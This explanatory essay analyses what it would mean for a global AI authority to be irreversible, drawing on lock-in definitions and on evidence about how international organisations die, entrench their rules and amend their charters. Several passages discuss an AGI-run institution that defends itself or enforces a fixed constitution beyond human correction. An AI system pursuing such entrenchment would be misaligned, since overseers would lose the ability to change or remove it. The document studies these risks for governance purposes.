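# What "irreversible" means for a global AI authority: surviving bodies, fixed rules and unchallengeable power

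## What people mean when they call a global AI authority irreversible

A global AI authority is an international body with binding power over who may build or run advanced AI. No such body exists, and the ideas for one differ mainly in how much it would do itself. The most modest is an inspectorate. Governments would agree on limits to AI development, the inspectorate's staff would visit data centres and report on who keeps to the limits, and the governments would decide how to respond to violations. A licensing body would have more control, because it would decide which companies may buy and run specialised chips in bulk. Training a large AI model takes many of these chips, so the body could stop a project before it began. The most ambitious idea is a joint project, in which governments would pool their money, chips and researchers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), perhaps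 on the understanding that nobody else may build it. AGI here means AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as people.

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü used to head an international inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Not everyone who wants limits on AI wants an authority to impose them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want the AI labs to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such an agreement would bind only the companies that signed it.

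The worry is that a body strong enough to stop the richest companies and states from building AI may also be strong enough to stop anybody from getting rid of it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, lists a permanent world government or global governing institution among the things that could become locked in once AGI exists. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023, first posted in October 2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers founded it and gave it the means to defend itself. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. Skeptics reply that no political institution has lasted for anything like that long.

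An inspectorate with a few hundred staff could hardly be irreversible in the way an armed institution run by AGI could be. It might still be irreversible in one of the several other ways the literature describes.

### Four accounts of lock-in

Writers on the long-term future mostly discuss irreversibility as "lock-in". Roughly, a lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the future is very unlikely to turn out otherwise. But the people who use the term most define it differently, and the differences matter a lot for institutions.

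The philosopher Toby Ord treats irreversibility as a matter of what people are able to do. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts the catastrophes that would ruin humanity's prospects, from extinction to a civilisation stuck in a terrible form, by which aspects of the future they lock in, or make "almost impossible to change". Ord also spoke to the Los Angeles Review of Books about losing "the potential for humanity ever to get out of such a situation". *Value lock-in*, an entry on the discussion site EA Forum, goes further and describes the values that determine the long-term future as ones that "can no longer be altered".

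In the undated essay *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky defines lock-in as any case where the main features of a society stay fixed without end, perhaps for billions of years. His two examples of such features are who holds power and which religion or ideology prevails. Which of these persists hardly matters to his argument that events this century could shape the very distant future, but it matters a lot for a global AI authority. The same five governments might run the body for a century and rewrite its limits on AI every year, or the limits might outlast a dozen changes of leadership.

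Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by a fall in uncertainty, without reference to anyone's ability to reverse it. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at some time if there is notable uncertainty beforehand about how it will turn out, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one but still treats things like the weather as random. Suppose this observer gives even odds that private companies will be free to build AGI in the far future, then lowers the probability to one in a thousand after governments sign a treaty. The treaty was a lock-in event under this definition, whether the drop is due to armed guards, habit or general contentment.

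The definition includes some lock-in events that may seem odd, such as extinction. Another is a future in which independent groups settle space in many directions until no one can ever coordinate them again, which locks in the absence of any global authority. Anyone who wants to keep the future open therefore has to consider what the world might become unable to build, as well as what it might become unable to dismantle.

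Finnveden and co-authors considered Ord's wording and rejected it, because calling something almost impossible to change requires saying for whom, and what options they have. They point out that this is often hard with beings designed to dislike certain changes. Suppose an AI system enforces a treaty and has no wish to see it amended. Nothing stops the system from dropping the treaty, except that it will never want to. They would rather not have to decide whether such a system is able to drop it. They also admit that their own approach does not distinguish a society that rashly fixed its first guess about how to live from one that has thought for a long time and is unlikely to change its mind, but remains open to doing so.

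The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same point about human rulers in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He observes that "lock-in" suggests a state society cannot escape, which leaves out some of the central cases, where the people in power could change their views and remake society but never do. He thinks the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* is the best available but imprecise, because there is no settled threshold for "notable" uncertainty. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how well the future goes. In a footnote to the version collected in Forethought's *Better Futures*, he reports that the word "lock-in" caused a lot of confusion in drafts.

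Suppose a global AI authority has a council of nine that meets every January. Under the charter, the council can lift the authority's ban on AGI by a simple majority, and no one would stop it. But each member names a successor, and always names someone who supports the ban, so two hundred years later the ban still stands. On the EA Forum's wording, the ban was not irreversible, because five members could have ended it at any of the annual meetings. On the uncertainty definition, it may have been locked in from the first meeting, at least for those two centuries, provided a well-informed observer could have foreseen how the successions would go.

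A forecast that the ban will last two centuries doesn't show whether nobody can lift it or the council almost certainly will not. The two cases differ in what would have to happen for the forecast to fail. If nobody can lift the ban, persuading the council is pointless, and the useful work lies in amendment procedures or in keeping some outsider strong enough to step in. If the council can lift it but almost certainly will not, the outcome depends on who sits there and what arguments they hear. A skeptic who says "nothing stops a future council from repealing it" has answered only the claim that no one can lift the ban, not the claim that the council almost certainly will not. MacAskill allows that even a world dictator might later cede power or think hard about values. The essay still treats the dictatorship as a decisive event, because a dictator may well want to entrench that power and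 would face no pressure to listen to anyone who disagreed.

### Four blanks in every claim

To check the claim that a global AI authority would be irreversible, we need to know what would stay in place, whose efforts to change it would fail, how long it would last, and what reversing it would take.

The thing that persists could be the organisation, its rules, the people or states in charge, or some effect on the world that outlives them all. MacAskill cares much more about whether values persist than about whether a particular regime does. One of the essay's examples is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence. The answer could matter for the long run even if the dominant country's system of government later changed dramatically. A global AI authority could also have effects that outlast it. If it decided in its first decade who got access to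 AGI, abolishing it in its third decade might not undo much of the effect of that decision.

When people call an authority irreversible, the detail they most often leave out is *against whose efforts*. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution whose values could change only through certain people's decisions, which would make it "stable in the face of everything but those people's decisions". The council of nine is such an institution. Its members can reconsider the ban whenever they meet, but for everyone else it is effectively permanent. Finnveden and co-authors do not think this kind of stability is bad in itself. They find it plausibly good for an institution to withstand everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A ban that only a vote of the world's adults could lift would also be stable against everything but certain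 people's decisions, yet most people would feel quite differently about it than about the council's ban.

An authority has to last far longer to count as irreversible in the literature than in ordinary political fears. Karnofsky contrasts lock-in with "dynamism", which includes change over millennia, so a global authority that collapsed after three thousand years would count as dynamism. For Finnveden and co-authors, fixing the whole world's values temporarily still counts as lock-in if it lasts at least millions of years. A person can reasonably object to a treaty because their grandchildren could not get out of it, but that person has a much shorter period in mind.

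Whether the world should found such a body can depend on how long the harm lasts. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines that small terrorist groups have bioweapons able to kill everyone, with a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would bring the risk to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would take 5% off the value of civilisation at all future times. If a future with neither the extinction nor the government is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and founding it has 95, so the world should refuse. If the harm instead ends after the danger has passed, and affects only a tenth of the future's total value, the loss is half a point and founding the government is better, at 99.5 to 99. The two options are equal when the harm affects a fifth of the future's value. A thousand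 years of heavy-handed government would harm the people living under it, but would affect far less than a fifth of the total value for a civilisation with millions of good years ahead of it.

Leaders can also extend their time in power after the authority is founded. MacAskill describes leaders of a one-world government who can count on only ten years in power, use those years to secure twenty more, and then use the twenty to secure forty.

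The last thing to specify is how much difficulty and harm reversal would involve. Ord's "almost" leaves room for a difficult way out, and MacAskill describes the inescapable state as one where perhaps nobody has any "good escape options", which is weaker than having none. A state might be free to leave a licensing body but lose its supply of advanced chips if it did. A coalition might be able to remove the authority by going to war with it. Whether to call either arrangement reversible is partly a matter of taste, but one can try to estimate how difficult and harmful reversal would be. Founders can also choose which side has to act. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests reauthorisation clauses for major international treaties, under which a treaty lapses unless its members renew it, so those who want to keep the treaty have to assemble a majority.

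People can use evidence to argue about a specific claim of irreversibility, such as the claim that no group of member states short of all of them could lift the authority's ban on AGI in the next fifty years without losing their access to chips.

### Three senses of "irreversible"

Most disputes about a global AI authority are over what would stay in place and whose efforts to change it would fail. The usual answers give "irreversible" three different meanings. *Institutional survival* means that the body continues to exist, whatever it does and however weak it is. *Policy fixity* means that nobody can in practice change the body's rules or aims, whoever runs it. *Unchallengeable power* means that no actor or feasible coalition outside the body can restrain, replace or remove it.

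A tennis club can illustrate the difference between a surviving body, a fixed rule and unchallengeable power. If a club sold its courts in 1970 but still has a treasurer, a bank account and an annual dinner, only the organisation has survived. A second club might hold its land under a deed that requires white clothing on court forever and that no one has the authority to alter. Its members can replace the committee every spring, but each new committee must enforce the same rule. In a third club, the committee might own the only courts for fifty miles and appoint its own successors, with no member, judge or rival club able to do anything about it. That committee could relax its clothing rules tomorrow, but the players have no way to make it do so.

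The council of nine is like that last committee. If no outsider can restrain or remove it, it has unchallengeable power. But it doesn't have policy fixity, even after keeping the same ban for two hundred years, because new members could quickly lift the ban. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could also get policy fixity by building an AGI whose goal is to enforce a particular constitution, and giving it control of the police and the army. If the founders later regretted their constitution, they might be no more able to change it than anyone else.

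## When the body survives

There is plenty of evidence on institutional survival, meaning whether a body continues to exist. Political scientists have counted the hundreds of international bodies that governments have founded since 1815, many of which have disappeared. But to count the bodies that have disappeared, researchers must first decide whether a body that changes its name, members or function is still the same body.

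### Is the successor the same body?

The victors of the First World War set up the League of Nations to keep the peace. Its members dissolved it in April 1946, and at its last assembly the British statesman Robert Cecil declared, "The League is dead, long live the United Nations." The UN took over the League's Geneva offices, its archives and some of its money, and about 200 League officials went to work for the UN. But the UN had a new charter, and its members included the United States, which had never joined the League, and the Soviet Union, which the League had expelled for invading Finland. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, count the League as dead because governments chose to build a new organisation rather than repair the old one. The Correlates of War project, whose list of international organisations most researchers start from, counts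 it as replaced.

The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) is harder to classify. The United States created it in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid to Europe. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, describes how the members kept meeting after the aid ran out, failed to agree on a free trade area, and in 1961 turned the body into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which reviews national economies and collects data. The OECD's founding convention, in the British treaty record FCDO (1962), provides for the "reconstitution" of the old organisation as the new one. Gray treats the two as one organisation that changed. The Correlates of War list classified the OEEC as replaced in an earlier version and as dead in the latest one. Dijkstra and Debre classify it both ways in a single article, first as a body that governments put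 to a new use and later as one of the major organisations that died.

International lawyers say a body is still the same if it changes its name or headquarters but keeps roughly the same members and mandate. If the members or mandate change more deeply, they say the old body has ended and a successor has replaced it. How deep the change must be is largely a matter of judgement, as the OEEC shows.

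People living under an AI authority would have little reason to care about its legal identity. Suppose governments abolish a licensing body after a scandal and replace it with an agency that has the same inspectors, the same register of chips and the same list of forbidden training runs. A researcher might well count the first body as dead, but a company that wanted to train a forbidden model would be no better off. An authority could also keep its name and building while its members reduce it to publishing reports. It would then count as a survivor even though it had lost the powers people feared. Anyone who predicts that an authority will or won't survive should therefore say whether they mean the legal entity, the staff and equipment, or the work it does.

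### How often international organisations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018), the broadest count, covers 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) were no longer operating. The count leaves out bodies that other international organisations created. This gap is significant for an AI authority, because governments might well set one up through the UN, and earlier research on the years 1981 to 1992 found that such offshoots died more often than bodies that states had founded directly.

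"Died" covers several kinds of ending. Members formally dissolved 58 of the organisations, and another 48 faded away, which in this study means more than ten years without any sign of activity. Four ended when their founding treaties expired. Successors replaced 61, and 40 merged with another body or were absorbed by one, so nearly half of the deaths were handovers in which some of the work may have continued. Only about a fifth of the 561 organisations ended without a handover. Dijkstra and Debre use the Correlates of War list, which separates replacement from death, and report that 140 of 534 organisations (26%) died.

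The dead organisations had lasted 23 years on average, and 51% of them died within two decades of their founding. That average leaves out the 343 organisations that were still alive, so it isn't the life expectancy of an international organisation. If ten bodies started work in 1950, four collapsed at the age of 20 and the other six were still running in 2015, the average age at death would be 20. But the ten would already have lasted 47 years on average, and that figure would keep rising for as long as any of the six survived. Young organisations distort the average further, because a body founded in 1995 could be among the dead by 2015 only if it had died at 20 or younger. Yet 11 of the 24 organisations that governments founded before 1900 were still operating in 2015, more than a century after their founding.

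Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also finds that organisations are most fragile in their first three decades, and that their prospects stabilise at around 50 years. Age itself may protect them, because staff become expert and governments arrange their affairs around the organisation. Or the weak ones may fail early, leaving the strong ones. Either way, people who want to get rid of a new AI authority would have their best chance in its first few decades.

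The study compares kinds of organisation using a proportional hazards model, which estimates how likely a body is to die at any given moment if it has survived until then. The model therefore includes the surviving bodies that the 23-year average leaves out. Organisations with global membership were the least likely to die. European regional bodies were about seven times as likely to die as global ones, and African and American regional bodies about six times. A likely reason is that a regional crisis can end a regional body, while a global one still has members elsewhere who want its services. But success also attracts members, so some global bodies may be large because they were already robust.

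Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reports that a broad remit also helps a body survive, since it can lose one of its jobs and keep going. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) ran a similar model on newer data and found mixed support for this. Their estimates imply that general-purpose organisations face about a sixth of the risk of death that economic ones do, but they found no clear advantage when they measured breadth of scope separately.

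An AI inspectorate would be hard to classify as either a technical or a security organisation, because it would do technical work on a subject that governments regard as a matter of national security. Technical bodies are among the most likely to survive. The Universal Postal Union has lasted since 1874, partly because no government has much to gain from wrecking it. Security organisations have the highest death rates, although that result is statistically significant only if succession counts as survival. An earlier body that mixed technical work with security concerns was a European conference for the technical unification of the railways, which began work in 1882 on making rolling stock interchangeable between countries. But armies moved by rail, and France and Germany fought for control of the conference. It was practically deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938.

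Size also seems to help organisations survive. Dijkstra and Debre call an organisation major if at least half of the world's states belonged to it at some point, it had strong powers such as binding arbitration, or it employed 50 or more people. On the Correlates of War list, 10% of the 153 major organisations had ceased to exist, compared with 33% of the minor ones. None of the 11 that met all three conditions had.

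After checking doubtful cases by hand, Dijkstra and Debre counted 21 major organisations as dead, though they admit that some are borderline. They note that one, a commission that protects the river Moselle from pollution, still has a working office in Trier. The organisations ended for very different reasons. The Warsaw Pact and the Soviet bloc's economic council ended in 1991, as Soviet power collapsed. Several older bodies were replaced by the more ambitious organisations that governments built after 1945. A body for developing the Kagera River in East Africa ended after its staff had to flee the war in Rwanda.

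Founders of an AI authority might think most about the International Refugee Organization. It had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949 and gave refuge or resettlement help to about 1.5 million people, but the United States paid more than half of its budget and wanted it closed. It shut in 1952, though the refugee problem continued outside Europe. Governments had always meant it to be temporary, but they have kept many other organisations that they said would be temporary.

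Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied what protects international organisations, using a sample of 150. Only the size of an organisation's secretariat significantly predicted whether it avoided outright death. They also tested wars between members, economic crises, domestic politics and the flexibility of the founding treaty. They think secretariat size matters because officials with enough colleagues and resources can fight for their organisation's survival. Powerful states may instead pay for large secretariats only in organisations they already intend to keep, and Debre and Dijkstra say they do not try to settle the question. Under either explanation, an authority with thousands of inspectors would rank among the more durable organisations in their sample.

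### Bodies that barely function

Many of the organisations that count as alive do very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed at free trade among their members. Gray counted an organisation as dead in any year when the standard yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. An active organisation was functioning if its members traded with each other at least as much as a standard economic model predicts from factors such as the size of their economies, the distance between them and shared languages. If they traded less, it was a "zombie". Zombies kept their offices open without making progress on their goals. About 52% of the organisations were functioning, nearly 38% were zombies and about 10% were dead.

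The trade test is rough, because members may trade too little for reasons no secretariat could fix, and a body that fails at its first job may succeed at another. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade after its founding in 1975, but from 1990 it moved into peacekeeping and became good at it. Even so, if the figure is anywhere near 38%, survival is a poor guide to whether an organisation is doing what its founders wanted.

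Gray argues that organisations stay active when they can attract good staff and their staff can act without constant political control. The Caribbean Community has its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, which was fairly prosperous when the organisation began but later became poor and violent. The secretariat then struggled to fill its senior posts. An AI authority could find hiring even harder in any city, because the people best able to inspect advanced AI systems could instead work for the companies that build them.

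In August 2026 Gray proposed a framework with four states: life, stagnation, change and decline. An analyst classifies an organisation by comparing how often it meets and how much it produces with its own past record. Steady or rising meetings and output indicate life. If the meetings continue while output falls, the organisation is probably stagnating. New kinds of output suggest change, as when the World Bank moved in the 1960s from financing power stations and roads to broader work on development. When meetings and output both fall for a long time, the organisation is in decline. The West Indian Federation, a union of ten Caribbean territories founded in 1958, had ceased to exist by 1962, after Jamaica left in 1961 and Trinidad and Tobago soon followed. Gray points out that none of the four states shows whether an organisation does any good, since a busy one can produce a lot of useless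 work.

Stagnation may be the most important of these states for an AI authority. Gray notes that a minimally active organisation can keep its legal authority, institutional memory and means of coordination at low cost, so governments can revive it when politics change. An AI authority might carry out no inspections for fifteen years while its treaty still entitled it to license every large purchase of chips. Opponents might think they had beaten it, until a frightening accident or an ambitious government brought it back.

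It can be hard to tell whether a dormant organisation has resumed work. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organisation of North African states, stopped meeting in 1994 after Libya refused to take its turn as president. Gray reported in 2018 that it met in full again in 2012. But Dijkstra and Debre write that it has not met since 2007, and they list it among dead organisations, though they note that its secretariat still exists.

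### What happens when members leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas compared withdrawals with deaths in 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, and later extended the data to 2020. They found no significant link between an average withdrawal and the organisation's death. Only 7% of the deaths came after any withdrawal, and 40% of departing states later rejoined. Losing several members at once made no significant difference either. One explanation they offer is that the departing state often disagreed with all the others, so the remaining members may find it easier to cooperate.

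This evidence is weaker than it sounds because deaths and withdrawals are both rare, which makes the estimate very imprecise. The published figures are consistent with a withdrawal cutting the risk of death in the following year by more than half, or multiplying that risk by six.

They did find a significant effect when a founding member left. The estimate implies that the organization's risk of death in the following year is roughly five times the usual. But a founder's exit may be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. Founders left the Warsaw Pact before it ended, and the end of the Cold War explains both events.

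The oddest result is that organisations seemed safer after an economically powerful member left. The estimate implies almost no risk of death the following year. Models usually produce such an extreme estimate when no organisation in the group died during the period studied, so it is poor evidence that losing a powerful member protects an organisation. Five of the 51 organisations that lost one did eventually die. There is better evidence that such exits seldom kill an organisation. The United States withdrew from 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011 and rejoined six of them, and none of the 12 had died. When it left the UN's industrial development agency in the 1990s, the agency lost a quarter of its budget. The agency cut staff and reorganised, Britain and Germany decided to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money.

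A few organisations, however, depend on one particular member. The International Bauxite Association was a group of countries that mined the ore used to make aluminium. Australia, which produced 30% of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave. Other important members also left, and the association collapsed. An AI licensing body would have a similar weakness if its control of chips depended on the few countries that design and manufacture them. If one of those countries left and began selling to anyone, the body could continue to meet, but its licences would have much less effect.

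The data stop before the latest American withdrawals. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, a year after giving notice, and in the same month President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, many of them parts of the UN. The World Health Organization has cut staff and spending but continues to operate. It is too early to judge the effect on the other bodies, partly because of how researchers define death. They count an organisation as dead only when its members formally close it, fewer than three members remain, its secretariat shuts or it has gone ten years without a full meeting. A body that the American exit has already crippled could therefore still count as alive in 2035. Many of the UN bodies would not appear in the data at all, because other international organisations created them.

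### Would an AI authority die too?

A skeptic can argue from this evidence that a global AI authority would probably end too, and that talk of it lasting forever is fantasy. More than a third of international organisations have ceased to exist, many of the survivors do very little, and even the League of Nations lasted less than thirty years.

The headline figure overstates how likely even a modest inspectorate would be to close. An AI inspectorate should be compared with large organisations that have global membership, most of which still exist. The historical record largely supports people who worry that such a body would outlive its usefulness and still exist when their grandchildren are old.

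The skeptic's case is stronger over longer periods. In the data of von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, about 0.7% of organisations died in an average year. At that steady rate, a body has about an even chance of lasting a century and less than one chance in a thousand of lasting a millennium. Older organisations face a lower risk, but *AGI and Lock-in* makes claims about millions of years, and even a body with a one-in-a-million risk of ending each year would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Anyone who expects an authority to last that long needs a reason to think its yearly risk would be thousands of times lower than the historical average.

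*AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason why an authority run by AGI might outlast the organisations in these studies, and the historical average can't refute it. Those organisations depended on states for money and force. Their members could stop paying, as the United States wanted to do with the refugee organisation, or leave, as Jamaica left the West Indian Federation. They could also replace the organisation by treaty, as they did with the League, or go to war with one another. The organisation couldn't prevent any of this. An authority that AGI ran and defended might not need its members' money or soldiers once it was running. If so, the usual causes of death would threaten it much less. There could be new causes, such as a fault in the AI systems or a fight among the people who controlled them, but we can't tell how common those would be from two centuries of river commissions and trade bodies.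 The record therefore doesn't show whether such an authority would last.

The closest historical exception is the European Commission of the Danube. The great powers created it in 1856, after the Crimean War, to keep the mouth of the river open to shipping. Ardeleanu (2020), in *The European Commission of the Danube, 1856-1948*, describes how delegates of rival empires gradually turned a body for difficult hydraulic works into an independent political actor. It had its own ships, police and courts. It collected dues from passing vessels, could borrow on private markets, and issued binding regulations without its members having to approve each one. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes its powers as close to those of a sovereign state.

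This independence probably helped the commission last. It survived the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 and was one of only three European regional organisations to survive the First World War. Its counterpart on the Rhine, which also had unusual autonomy, was another. After the war the victors removed Russia, Austria, Germany and Turkey from the Danube commission, so the body continued but the group of states in charge of it changed.

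It did not survive the next struggle over Eastern Europe. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni dates its end to 1939, when Russian expansion was undermining Western control of the river, while Ardeleanu's history runs to 1948. Either way, it lasted more than eighty years, far longer than the average for dead organisations, though one case can't show how much its police and income contributed to that. They were enough to govern river traffic but could not protect it from the armies of the great powers. An AI licensing body with its own inspectors and fee income would be in much the same position. None of the 561 organisations had more force than its members did.

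## When the rules cannot be changed

The OECD exists because governments could give an old organisation new work. Policy fixity would rule out any such change to a body's rules or aims.

### Text, interpretation, policy and aims

"Rules or aims" covers the authority's founding text, the interpretation of that text, day-to-day policy and ultimate aims. The founding text might say that nobody may build AGI until they have shown that it is safe. Somebody then has to interpret this by deciding what counts as AGI and what would show that it is safe. Day-to-day policy fills in the rest, such as how many chips a company may buy without a licence and how often inspectors visit. The ultimate aims are the authority's reasons for doing any of this, which might be to protect the public or to protect the lead of the countries that founded it.

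Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Lawyers could interpret the word "safe" so broadly that the charter allowed almost anything, without any change to its text. Or the charter might be easy to amend while the limit on chips was nearly impossible to change, because every company with a licence wanted to keep its rivals out. Aims can also change without anyone noticing. If officials who cared about the public retired and friends of the licensed companies replaced them, the charter and the chip limit might both survive, but the authority would use them for a different purpose.

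A company that wants to train a model next year cares about the authority's day-to-day policy, while someone worried about the next million years cares mostly about its aims. Most of the historical evidence is about founding texts, partly because amendments are easy to count, so it bears only indirectly on policy or aims.

### Formal and functional entrenchment

Entrenchment means making a rule or a holder of power harder to change or remove. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) divides it into two kinds. Formal entrenchment works through the legal procedure for making changes. For example, a charter might require a two-thirds vote, give some members a veto, or forbid any amendment of a particular clause. Functional entrenchment leaves the procedure unchanged but makes it politically harder or more expensive to use.

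They borrow an example from two other legal scholars, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. A legislature wants to keep bicycles out of a park for good, but later legislatures can repeal any ban it passes. So it tears up the concrete paths and lays gravel. A later legislature can lift the ban by an ordinary vote, but it will have to pay for new paths before anyone can comfortably ride there.

Congress could abolish Social Security, the American state pension, by ordinary legislation, but the people who receive it protect it. Older Americans were not a strong political force before the programme began in the 1930s. It gave them an income to defend and a reason to organise. President Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme. Politicians can also entrench a policy by weakening its opponents. In 2011, Republicans in Wisconsin cut back the bargaining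 rights of public-sector unions, whose support mostly helped Democrats win elections, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor.

A third method is to move the decision elsewhere. The US Federal Reserve and other central banks agreed through the Basel Accords on how much capital banks must hold. An American politician who wants a lower figure has to contend with both the Federal Reserve's independence and the consequences of breaking an international agreement. Levinson and Sachs also cite research finding that, after the Second World War, new democracies were keener on binding human rights treaties than old ones were, because their leaders wanted protection against whoever might overthrow them. A government that expected its successors to deregulate AI could join a global AI authority for much the same reason.

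An AI licensing body could become functionally entrenched without anyone planning it. Licensed companies would have spent heavily on complying with the rules, and would benefit from a system that kept competitors out. The start-ups with most to gain from repeal might never be founded, so nobody would lobby on their behalf. If the body made manufacturers build locks into their chips, a later council could repeal the requirement quickly, but the locked chips would remain in the data centres.

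These defences can fail, however. American airlines benefited for forty years from rules that limited competition, and most of them fought to keep those rules, but Congress abolished the rules in 1978. Levinson and Sachs note that deregulation then left the industry less united and so less able to press for the old system. The airlines' defeat therefore helped to protect deregulation.

A rule can also last a long time without being entrenched. Laws against murder persist because nearly everyone still wants them. Levinson and Sachs consider a rule entrenched if something stops a present majority from getting its way. By that test, a fifty-year-old ban on AGI that most people would vote for again tomorrow is not entrenched. They admit that the line is hard to draw when a policy creates its own popularity, and they take people's preferences as given, however those preferences arose. This omission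 matters for AI because people who have grown up under a ban, and have never seen what AGI could do for them, may support the ban partly for that reason.

### The UN Charter

The UN Charter is a good test of formal entrenchment, because almost every state belongs to the UN and the amendment procedure is strict. United Nations (1966), a protocol recording the Charter's first amendments, quotes the procedure from Article 108 of the Charter. Two thirds of the members of the General Assembly must vote for a change. Two thirds of the UN's members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

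The UN has 193 members, so a two-thirds majority is 129. An amendment binds every member once it takes effect, so as many as 64 governments could be bound by a rule they had refused to ratify. This cannot happen to any of the five permanent members, because each can block an amendment by not ratifying it.

Article 109 offers a second way to start amending the UN Charter. Two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call a conference to review all of it, according to the text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt (1973). No permanent member can veto the conference, but two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent ones, must ratify any changes it recommends. Governments have never held such a conference.

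An example with invented numbers shows how much difference the vetoes make. If each of the five permanent members would accept a particular change with probability 0.8, and they decide independently, the chance that all five accept it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The change would probably fail even though each member would probably accept it. If the Charter required only four of the five to accept, the chance of success would be about 74%.

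The 33% is the chance for one attempt. If supporters tried once a decade and each government decided afresh each time, the chance of at least one success in fifty years would be about 86%. Vetoes of this kind would delay a change for a long time but probably not prevent it. A veto becomes close to permanent when the same government has the same reason to refuse every time, as it would if the amendment took away its veto. The chance of success would then be roughly zero even if the other four governments were all enthusiastic. Designers of an AI authority should therefore worry less about the number of vetoes than about whether a veto holder would lose from the changes that people are most likely to want.

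Amendments to the Charter have passed on three occasions, and United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* gives the dates.

| Adopted | In force | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 1963 | August 1965 | Security Council enlarged from 11 members to 15, with nine votes instead of seven needed for a decision; Economic and Social Council enlarged from 18 to 27 |
| December 1965 | June 1968 | Nine Security Council votes instead of seven needed to call a review conference |
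| December 1971 | September 1973 | Economic and Social Council enlarged from 27 members to 54 |

All of these changes made room for new members or adjusted the voting numbers to match, and none changed the veto. No amendment has passed since 1973, despite decades of argument about who should sit on the Security Council.

But the first amendments were less predictable than they look now. When the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council in 1963, only one of the five permanent members voted in favour: China, then represented by the government in Taiwan. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Within two years all five had ratified the change. Dozens of newly independent countries wanted seats, and probably no permanent member wanted to be the one that kept them out. An observer who treated the 1963 votes as fixed preferences would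 have expected the amendment to fail.

Governments have also changed how the UN works without amending the Charter. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for important Security Council decisions, which seems to mean that all five must vote yes. In practice, the Council lets a decision pass when a permanent member abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted this in 1971. The Charter doesn't mention peacekeeping, yet the UN has sent peacekeepers to dozens of conflicts. The Charter also still lists the Soviet Union as a permanent member, although Russia has occupied the seat since 1991.

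Taiwan's government lost its veto through a change of this kind. In 1971 the General Assembly decided that the government in Beijing, not the one in Taiwan, was the lawful representative of China. The Charter gave the seat to "the Republic of China", and that wording stayed the same. Taiwan's government could not use its veto to block the decision, because the General Assembly treated the matter as a question of who represented an existing member. The UN's founding text is therefore close to fixed, but its interpretation has sometimes changed a great deal.

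Judges' interpretations of a fixed text can also become hard to change. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018), by a professor at Columbia Law School, describes how judges have to adapt a text through interpretation when it cannot be amended. Their authority depends on the belief that they are following the law, and people will doubt that if judges overrule too many of their own earlier decisions. As a partial remedy, the article suggests that when two sources of law could settle a dispute, judges should use the one that is easier to amend. A tribunal attached to an AI authority could, for example, decide a case under the current chip regulations, where next year's council could correct a mistake, rather than under the charter.

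### Do amendment rules predict amendments?

The UN is a single case. Researchers have compared many national constitutions, which aren't treaties but have similar amendment procedures. These researchers disagree about how much the procedures matter.

Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), found that a country's amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than its "amendment culture", meaning people's shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable. They measured this culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution, so a country that often amended its old constitution will probably amend its new one often too.

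*The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that this measure makes American amendment culture look very resistant to change, because Americans never amended their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But amending the Articles required the agreement of all thirteen states. If each state independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, to take an invented figure, all thirteen would agree only about 5% of the time. In the 1780s a proposal to let Congress tax imports failed because Rhode Island refused. The absence of amendments may reflect the strict rule at least as much as the country's attitudes. Democracies that replace their constitutions mostly keep the same amendment procedure, so a similar amendment rate from one constitution to the next could come from the unchanged rules.

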